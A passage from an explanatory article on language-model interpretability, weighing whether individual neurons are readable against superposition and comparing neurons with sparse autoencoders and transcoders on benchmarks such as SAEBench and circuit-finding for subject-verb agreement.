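before the model rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here e_w is the vector for token w in the output matrix. Suppose v·e_w is 0.5 for "tea" and −0.1 for "table". An activation of 4 multiplies the first by e², or about 7.4, and the second by e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.67, so "tea" becomes 11 times more likely relative to "table". The dot products are the same on every text, so researchers can rank the whole vocabulary by them once and read off what the neuron promotes.

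The team sampled 10 value vectors from each layer of the 16-layer model and the 12-layer GPT-2, and asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another promoted relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose". For comparison, annotators examined random vectors and the outputs of whole layers. The table shows the share of top tokens that they matched to a concept. For the value vectors and layer outputs, this share excludes patterns of punctuation and very common words.

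| What annotators read | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons' values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors are a baseline for how readily people find patterns in noise, and the values scored clearly higher. In GPT-2 the gap was widest for patterns of meaning, which accounted for 24.9% of the values' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. The last row is perhaps the best argument here for studying neurons. A layer's output is nearly unreadable as a whole, but much of it becomes readable when researchers split it up by neuron.

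The team also increased the weight of just 10 of the neurons they had read in GPT-2, which cut the toxicity of its generated text by almost half. This suggests that the word lists reflect real effects.

However, reading neurons individually doesn't show what they produce together. In the 2020 study, the layer's top word matched none of its neurons' top words in at least 68% of cases.

Word lists are a further problem in early layers. Multiplying a neuron's value by the output matrix assumes that the value is already in the form the matrix uses, although many later layers may still transform it. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models of about GPT-2's size and translated each feed-forward layer's output into token scores. Through most of the network, these scores were at about 85 degrees to the model's final scores, so they barely pushed towards the eventual prediction.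 The angle fell only in the last four layers, to about 55 degrees. This is compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding of concepts in every layer, since a vector can promote words for food even when the model's final prediction is not a food word. But it means that an early neuron's word list may miss most of what the neuron does.

The J-lens, a newer tool, is meant to account for the later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic to identify concepts that a model is poised to put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Elie's *J-space, open models*, an informal set of experiments that an AI model largely ran and wrote up, explains the calculation. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer, measure how it changes at the final layer, and average the response over many texts to get a matrix J. They then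 read a value v as EJv instead of Ev, where E is the output matrix.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the vector for "tea" in E is (1, 0) and an early neuron's value is (0, 1). The direct reading for "tea" is 0. If later layers typically turn a change of (0, 1) into (0.8, 0.2), the J-lens reading is 0.8. The neuron promotes "tea" through those later layers. Because J is an average, the J-lens reading can be wrong for a particular text.

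### Automated descriptions

Reading neurons by hand is slow. The students who annotated value vectors for Geva and colleagues took an average of 8.5 minutes per vector. At that rate, annotating all 65,536 neurons of the 16-layer model would take more than 9,000 hours.

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons. One model describes a neuron from passages on which it fires, and the description's score depends on how well a second model can predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The results seemed to confirm that neurons were a poor unit of analysis. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

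A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is unreadable. The model that described the neuron may have missed the pattern, or the model that tested the description may have misapplied a good one. Later work improved the tools. In 2024, Choi and colleagues published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a small model they had trained for the task. Tigges and colleagues now have AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it.

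### Cammarata's case against the famous examples

Cammarata contributed to the 1.7% figure and to the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argues that he and others misread that evidence, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The essay returns to a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image model. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. The circuit became the standard example of superposition in a real network. But such storage is useful only if something reads it, and Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He sees only ordinary generalisation and composition in the circuit, and knows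 of no other published circuit with the required structure.

That removes one example of superposition but doesn't show that superposition is rare. His retrained models provide stronger evidence. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. In models of the same size, trained on the same data but with more recent architectural improvements, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

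Cammarata also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were at work, a network with too few neurons should have neurons that each respond to unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition in these image models, as long as others agree about which neurons are interpretable. Language models may be different, since they have to store many rare facts.

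Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated.

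Recursive generalization and superposition give different reasons why things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network groups things because they interfere little, and many other groupings would have worked almost as well. If each use instead grew out of an earlier one, as recursive generalization holds, new uses should appear next to existing ones during training. Cammarata reports that this holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1. But people are good at inventing links, as the 2022 study showed with random vectors. In a fair test, raters would also look for such chains between randomly paired uses, and researchers would count how often they found one.

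The essay's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. These assess each neuron's positive and negative poles separately.

| Cammarata's assessment | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

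Cammarata cautions that these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what a person regards as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and people around him. Counting weak activations therefore gives more jobs per neuron, though usually related ones. Closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two.

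Errors in the tools can make neurons look harder to interpret than they are. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it often fired when "boat" was the next word, and the tool showed only the preceding text. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when they activated strongly. He considers any single score a rough guide, but says early reviewers felt they had no reference point without one.

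The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and answer different questions. Bills and colleagues asked whether a description could predict a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether the neuron has one main job. A neuron could have one main job and still be hard to predict. Nobody outside Goodfire seems to have checked the 90% figure yet, although inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of it in late November. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, are more guarded, writing that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that the label can depend on what counts as a single concept.

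### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, defend neurons differently. They accept that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs and ask whether those neurons also write unrelated things. They read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Their clearest example is the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts that make it fire cover unrelated topics, but the neuron writes the same thing each time. The automated description from Choi and colleagues covers only when the neuron fires, and it doesn't mention "John".

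A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push that certain contexts switch on. These contexts can look like a random assortment because all they need to share is that the same push helps the prediction.

In the earlier example of how training favours polysemantic neurons, one neuron fired in contexts A and B, which led to different tokens. It had to promote both tokens whenever it fired, so in context A half of its effect went to the wrong token. If A and B lead to the same token, the neuron still fires in both contexts but only has to promote that token. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the neuron's outputs, because what makes it fire is the same in both.

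Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This suggests that neurons with mixed outputs are rare, and that many neurons researchers have called polysemantic resemble the "John" neuron.

They also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is evidence against the worry that representations change from layer to layer. But in the small models Oskin studied, the directions for concepts turned together from one layer to the next. The models differ greatly in size, which may explain the disagreement.

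Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, and that these form several readable paths to the answer. They also confirm that recall is spread across the layer. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but this would be true of a system with several paths even if every neuron in it were easy to read. For example, if any two of three paths are enough to produce the right answer, the model still gets the fact right when one is switched off.

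One advantage of judging neurons by their outputs is that a neuron's value vector is the same on every text, so apart from a change of sign its output can't vary in meaning as its inputs do. Shone and Dunlap still had to establish that this vector usually carries one recognisable concept. Their approach also leaves out information that some researchers need. For example, the "John" neuron's output doesn't show whether the model is processing a Gospel or a hacking tool. And because the J-lens translates effects into words, it's a poor guide to a neuron whose main effect is to prepare a later computation.

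### The reply from defenders of superposition

Defenders of superposition can accept nearly all of this evidence, because polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could be polysemantic without superposition if the features were at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. AlexNet, an old image model, may be an example. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that AlexNet's neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations than its principal components do. Principal components are always at right angles to one another, and there are never more of them than dimensions, so this result counts against neurons without supporting superposition.

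Even if most neurons have one main function, a layer could also hold further features in combinations of neurons. Cammarata's rereading would then weaken one argument for superposition without refuting superposition itself.

A more theoretical argument is about capacity. The forum comment *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that when features are sparse and training is long, a network would be inefficient if it used no superposition. The commenter, who comes from mathematics, finds it surprising that matching one feature to one neuron works at all. The 16-layer model, for example, has 65,536 neurons and a vocabulary of 267,744 words, so it couldn't give each word its own neuron, let alone each fact. One answer is that readable neurons can combine. A neuron for French and a neuron for law can together indicate French law without either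 changing its meaning.

That answer doesn't cover features that are spread thinly over many neurons. Suppose 400 neurons each fire at 0.05, and each has a value of length one that points mainly in its own direction but has a component of 0.1 along a shared direction. Each neuron adds only 0.005 along the shared direction, but together they add 2, as much as one neuron with an activation of 2 whose value points straight along it. The concept would not appear in any neuron's word list or top passages.

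Most learned features seem to be spread across neurons, at least in small models, as Nanda found when replicating Bricken and colleagues' work. Geva and colleagues examined neurons one at a time by their strongest activations, and Cammarata's audits largely do the same. This method would miss a feature spread across neurons even if every neuron examined were readable.

Researchers can test for such features by deleting the weak activations and checking whether the model still predicts well. Tigges and colleagues did this and found only modest damage. But researchers usually average the loss over all tokens, which can hide the damage from deleting a rare feature. The Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied made up 0.13% of their training tokens. If deleting a feature for Arabic script raised the loss on those tokens by 2, a severe failure, the average loss would rise by only 0.0026.

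## How the two approaches score on the same tests

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with learned features in only one small layer. Ye and colleagues tested both on the same benchmark, in every layer of five models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE features.

Ye and colleagues used dictionaries that other groups had released. The SAEs, trained on feed-forward outputs, had about 16,000 features for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Transcoders were available only for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. To score neurons with software written for SAEs, they treated the neurons' activations as the code and their value vectors as the contribution vectors. They tested all the neurons together, and then only the 10 with the largest absolute activations on each token.

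They also tried rescaling each activation by the length of the neuron's value vector. This changed the scores very little, because the lengths fall in a narrow range. As a control, they scored the neurons of randomly initialised models.

### The tests and the results

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, designed the benchmark to check several properties of an SAE, since a good trade-off between sparsity and error doesn't guarantee useful features. Ye and colleagues report these tests:

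| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the layer's output the units rebuild |
| Absorption | On words that start with a given letter, how much of the first-letter signal comes from units other than the main ones for that letter (lower is better) |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a simple classifier detects a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from a few units |
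| Automated description | How accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a unit, given only a description of it |
| RAVEL isolation | After an edit to one fact about something, how often the other facts stay the same |
| RAVEL causality | How often that edit changes the intended fact |
| Spurious-correlation removal | How much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers delete the 20 units most associated with it |

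These are the scores for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
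| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

And for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | SAE | All neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.594 | 1.000 | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Absorption | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
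| Sparse probing | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Automated description | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.954 | – |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.006 | – |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

The random model's explained variance of 1.000 confirms that a perfect score here says nothing about what a layer has learned.

### All the neurons, or only the strongest ten

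Ye and colleagues argue that the methods are comparable because the differences between them are much smaller than the variation across random seeds and layers. On sparse probing in Gemma, for example, the SAE scores 0.846 ± 0.161 and the full set of neurons scores 0.827 ± 0.158. But these ranges also include differences between datasets, and a hard dataset lowers every method's score. If one method scored 0.95 and 0.65 on two datasets and another scored 0.93 and 0.63, their ranges would overlap almost completely, even though the first method scored higher on both.

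In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise more directly by running each test five times on the same SAE. He used the spread of the results to calculate how large the gap between two scores must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The SAE was trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, so these thresholds are only a rough guide to other cases. The table compares them with the SAEs' leads in Ye and colleagues' results, listing the lead on Gemma first and the lead on Llama second.

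| Test | SAE's lead over all neurons | SAE's lead over top-10 neurons | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.019, 0.003 | 0.078, 0.047 | 0.012 |
| Automated description | 0.072, 0.066 | 0.010, 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.129, 0.171 | 0.125, 0.189 | 0.031 to 0.086, depending on how many units researchers delete |

The layer roughly matches the SAE on probing when all its neurons are kept, and on descriptions when only the top 10 are kept. In each case, it does clearly worse than the SAE on the other test.

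This is plausibly because a neuron's weak activations carry some information that a classifier can use but also make the neuron harder to describe. Deleting them would then improve the description score and hurt the probing score. When Ye and colleagues tried other values of k on Gemma-2-2B, keeping more neurons raised the probing score and lowered the description score. An intermediate k might therefore leave neurons somewhat behind on both tests.

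The top-10 comparison also uses different sparsity levels for the two methods. The Gemma SAEs have an L0 close to 100, about ten times that of the neurons. This helps explain why the top 10 neurons in Gemma have an explained variance of only 0.160, compared with 0.699 for the SAE. The neurons' description score is nearly as good as the SAE's, but they reconstruct far less of the layer's output.

In Ye and colleagues' middle-layer results for sparse probing, the SAE scores higher than neurons in both models, although its lead in Llama is too small to be meaningful. They nevertheless describe neurons as comparable or slightly better. More surprisingly, the random model beats the top 10 neurons in both models. Many of the properties in this test are easy to detect from vocabulary alone. Random weights still respond differently to different words, so a classifier can often tell French from English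 by averaging a few random neurons over a whole passage. Ye and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be picking up unintended signals of this kind. The random model also had the advantage of keeping all its neurons, and they don't report results for a random model limited to 10.

The description scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge can get most passages right without reading the descriptions. For each unit, SAEBench uses 14 passages, 10 random and 4 that activate the unit. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge who marks every passage as inactive gets 10 of 14 right, a score of 0.71. The full set of neurons in Gemma scores 0.710, although this baseline is less exact for neurons because random passages often activate them a little. The SAE's 0.782 is only about a quarter of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score. Ye and colleagues describe the test as having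 exactly two activating passages. If that is right, the same strategy would score 0.86, higher than every method in both tables.

Neurons in larger layers weren't easier to describe. Ye and colleagues ran the test on Pythia models whose layers had between 2,048 and 20,480 neurons. From the smallest layer to the largest, the description score fell from 0.727 to 0.693 with all the neurons, and from 0.766 to 0.698 with the top 10. This is at most weak evidence against superposition. One might expect scores to rise with layer size if neurons were hard to read mainly because there are too few of them, but larger models probably also represent more things.

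### Absorption, edited facts and spurious correlations

Neurons score almost perfectly on absorption. The test takes the direction in a model's activity that best indicates a word's first letter, and measures how much each unit contributes to it. If the main unit for words starting with S contributes 3 on the word "short", and a unit specific to "short" contributes 1, the absorption score for that word is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25.

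Neurons have no sparsity penalty pushing them towards absorption, so their absorption scores should be low. The random model also scores near zero (0.007 in Gemma and 0.002 in Llama), even though it can't have learned a unit for any letter. A score near zero therefore shows only that absorption is absent, not that the layer has a clean unit for each letter, so on its own it is weak evidence of quality.

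RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact without disturbing others. They might copy the activity of selected units from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. Ye and colleagues give this test more weight than spurious-correlation removal because its results are more consistent. But almost none of the edits worked. The highest causality score in either table is 0.012, and an edit that changes nothing leaves every other fact intact, so it gets full marks for isolation. The SAEs have both the highest isolation and the lowest causality, which would make sense if their edits did the least. (Ye and colleagues' results table marks lower causality as better, which contradicts their own definition of it.)

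The edits may have failed because of where they were made. The residual-stream SAE that Chanin tested had an average causality score of 0.676, but these edits changed only one feed-forward layer's output. That leaves in place whatever the other layers have added about Paris, so the change may be too small to override the fact. If so, the test can't distinguish neurons from learned features.

Spurious-correlation removal is the test on which SAEs have the clearest lead. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example biographies in which every doctor is a man, so that it confuses profession with gender. They then delete the units most associated with gender and measure

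score = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased and unbiased classifiers that an intervention closes. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time and the unbiased one 90%, an improvement to 65% scores 5/30, or about 0.17, which is roughly what the SAE achieves in Gemma. Deleting the same number of neurons, 20, scores only about 0.04. Keeping only the top 10 neurons on each token, so that the deleted neurons are a larger share of the active units, doesn't help.

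Ye and colleagues treat this result with caution because scores on the test can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units researchers delete. More seriously, Chanin found that with 500 deletions, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 10 deletions, scores still fell for two of four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, scores at large numbers of deletions fell as the SAEs' true quality improved. The SAEs' lead here is too large to be noise from rerunning the test, but it may not reflect better features.

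### One person's reading of 200 units

Ye and colleagues also took 50 random units for each method from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One author, who was not told which method a unit came from, read the 10 passages that most activated each unit and sorted the units into three groups. These included "superficial" units, which respond to something like a particular word or punctuation mark, and "conceptual" units, which respond to a topic or another higher-level idea.

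| Method | Superficial | Conceptual | Interpretable in total | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 14 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 18 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 15 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 27 | 23 |

The SAE and the full set of neurons differ by one interpretable unit, but with samples this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 percentage points in the neurons' favour to 20 in the SAE's. The study therefore can't establish that the two are equal, though it does rule out a gap as wide as the one in Bricken and colleagues' blind rating, at least for this layer and this annotator. The transcoder leads the SAE by 24 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but 10 of its 12 extra interpretable units are superficial.

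The annotator may also have recognised some of the neurons. In a related task, Ye and colleagues asked an annotator to guess which of four methods each unit came from, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The guesses were right for 86% of the units from the full set of neurons, but for at most 28% of the units from any other method. The neurons were easier to identify because the sizes of their activations looked different.

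The low totals are perhaps more informative than the differences between methods. For every method except the transcoder, the annotator could not interpret well over half of the units, even though the strongest activations tend to be the easiest to interpret. Cammarata reported that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. That figure comes from a larger model and a more thorough procedure, but the contrast shows how much these counts depend on the tools and the person judging.

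### A wider gap when weak activations count

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that learned features were far easier to describe than neurons. Their study also included Llama-3.1-8B. A language model wrote a description of each unit from 40 passages, and a judge then used the description in two tests. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the unit activates on those words. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. The table gives median scores.

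| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward SAE | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

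Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons in Llama score barely better than random ones, while Ye and colleagues found that the top 10 neurons score within 0.01 of an SAE in the same model. The choice of test passages could explain much of this disagreement. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activate the unit and 100 that don't, and drew the activating ones equally from each decile of activation strength. SAEBench uses a few activating passages, weighted towards strong activations.

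The same description of a neuron can score differently on the two tests if it is exactly right about the strongest tenth of the neuron's activations and useless for the rest. On SAEBench, the judge may recognise all 4 activating passages and reject all 10 random ones, for a perfect score. On Paulo and colleagues' test, the judge recognises 10 of the 100 activating passages and rejects all 100 non-activating ones, for a score of 110/200, or 0.55.

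The number of neurons kept matters for a similar reason. With a limit of 10, a neuron counts as active only when it is among the 10 strongest on that token, while a limit of 256 also counts much weaker activations. Both studies found higher description scores with fewer neurons. So a researcher can make neurons look nearly as good as learned features by keeping very few and testing strong activations, or much worse by keeping many and testing the full range. Testing the full range is fairer if weak activations matter to the model's output, but otherwise it penalises neurons for activity that has little effect.

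The Llama SAE in Paulo and colleagues' table also has about eight times as many features as the one Ye and colleagues used, roughly 262,000 in all. But in the Gemma rows, going from 16,000 to 131,000 features raises the score by only 0.03 to 0.04, so dictionary size probably explains a small part of the gap.

The coordinates of the residual stream are an even less suitable baseline. Karvonen and colleagues report that all their SAEs did much better on sparse probing than these coordinates, which scored 0.65 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Because the axes of the stream are arbitrary, that result is not evidence about neurons.

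*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, compares SAE features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. A stronger model described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predicted their activations, and the features scored significantly higher on average. The features also did better in a manual inspection of 50 of each, in which the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that SAEs clearly lead on descriptions when neurons keep all their activations.

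### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Any advantage learned features have over neurons may depend on the kind of dictionary. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the same models and the same 8 billion tokens. They also trained skip transcoders, which handle the linear part of the layer's behaviour separately. The table gives their results with 32 active features per token. The last column shows how much the language model's loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the layer's.

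| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

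The skip transcoders scored higher on every measure in all three models. Their descriptions also stayed accurate at weaker activations, where neurons did badly. The two kinds of dictionary were about equal on sparse probing and absorption.

This study didn't include neurons. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder beat the SAE on descriptions by less than 0.01, but that transcoder came from a different training run and had no skip connection. In their human study, the transcoder had almost twice as many interpretable units as the SAE, which agrees better with the 2025 results. Transcoders may therefore provide the strongest evidence for learned features over neurons, and a comparison limited to SAEs could understate the case for learned features.

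### What high description scores can hide

A unit that fires on a single word is easy to describe, even if it reveals little about how the model works. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised. In the larger models, the description scores were close to those of SAEs for the trained versions. But the scores don't reflect one difference between the two sets of features. Those from the random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

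A badly handicapped SAE may also score almost as well on these tests as a fully trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. If such a handicap lowers scores by only 0.03, then a gap of 0.01 between neurons and SAEs is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Such a small gap also doesn't mean that neurons and SAEs pick out the same things. Ye and colleagues found close matches among the neurons for only a small share of a transcoder's features.

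The standard description tests also cover only what makes a unit fire, so a neuron like Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would get no credit for having an effect much simpler than its triggers. In gated layers, Ye and colleagues' version counts only positive activations as firing, so the description may miss what the neuron does when its activation is negative.

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues strengthened a feature while the model was writing and tested whether a description of the feature's effect fitted the resulting text. One feature in Gemma-2-9B made the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores for their effects. They ran this test on SAE features but not on neurons, so it remains unclear whether neurons would close the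 gap with SAE features if researchers scored both by their effects on the output.

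## How few neurons a model needs

A description of a layer that includes every neuron is exact but very long, while one that keeps only the 10 strongest loses most of the variance in the layer's output. Explaining a single behaviour, such as why a model writes "are" instead of "is", may take far fewer neurons than ordinary text does, because it doesn't require reconstructing the whole output. Researchers have measured the two separately.

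### Testing a circuit for one grammatical choice

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B uses for subject-verb agreement. They used a benchmark from Marks and colleagues' *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Each item is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural, and so need different verb forms.

| Position of the verb | One sentence | Its partner |
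|---|---|---|
| Directly after the subject | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

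For each sentence type, the team used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They measured the model's preference, m, as its score for the correct verb minus its score for the partner's verb. To remove a neuron, they fixed its activation at its average over a set of sentences, a procedure called mean ablation.

Two numbers describe how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

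completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(all) is the preference of the intact model, and m(none) is the preference with every candidate neuron at its average. m(circuit) is the preference when only the circuit's neurons work normally, and m(rest) is the preference when only the other neurons do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 4 points, and the preference vanishes when every candidate neuron is at its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 points and the rest of the neurons give 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

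A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Shone and Dunlap found that models tend to recall a fact through several paths. If agreement worked the same way, and two groups of neurons could each produce the right verb, a circuit containing only one group would have a faithfulness near 1. But its completeness would be poor, also near 1, because the other group could produce the verb without it.

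Mean ablation limits what a small circuit can explain. The benchmark's sentences are very similar, so a neuron that detects an upcoming verb has much the same activation on all of them, and replacing that activation with its average over such sentences changes little. The circuit therefore explains the choice between singular and plural, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

### Why activations give smaller circuits than outputs

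Circuit size depends on what researchers count as a neuron. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from neuron activations, they needed about a hundredth as many units as when they used the coordinates of the layer's output, which earlier studies had treated as neurons. They think this is because the activations, unlike the outputs, have a privileged basis.

Suppose, for example, that one neuron carries the whole signal for "plural", and its value vector is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. The circuit has one unit if we count activations, but if we count output coordinates, each unit carries only 1/4,096 of the signal, so even a circuit of 100 coordinates keeps only about 2.4% of it.

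Consistent with this, importance scores in Llama had a wider spread and more outliers for neuron activations than for output coordinates. The team built each circuit from the highest-scoring units, so a few outliers could account for much of the effect. Switching from output coordinates to neuron activations was enough to close most of the gap between neurons and SAE features, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

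### How RelP scores a neuron

The rest of the gap came from the method of choosing neurons. The most direct way to measure a neuron's importance is activation patching, in which researchers copy its activation from one sentence of a pair into the other and rerun the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so patching each one separately would take that many runs for every token position in every pair.

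A method based on gradients takes less compute. A single backward pass gives the slope of m with respect to every neuron, meaning how fast m changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying a neuron's slope by the difference in its activation between the two sentences estimates how much patching that neuron would change m.

The estimate can be badly wrong, because a slope is reliable only for very small changes. For example, the Swish function has a slope of zero at its lowest point, where the input is about −1.28. A gradient that passes through this point vanishes, so everything upstream seems to have no effect along that path. Integrated gradients, the method in the original benchmark, reduces such errors by averaging the slope over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used 10 steps, which took 10 backward passes.

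Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one. It computes the slopes in a linearised copy of the model, which produces the same output on the given text but treats some of its parts as constants:

- Swish multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). RelP freezes that factor at its current value, so an input of −1.28 gets a slope of about 0.22 instead of zero.
- Before each layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. RelP freezes the divisor.
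- Attention layers mix information from several positions. RelP freezes how much weight each position gets.
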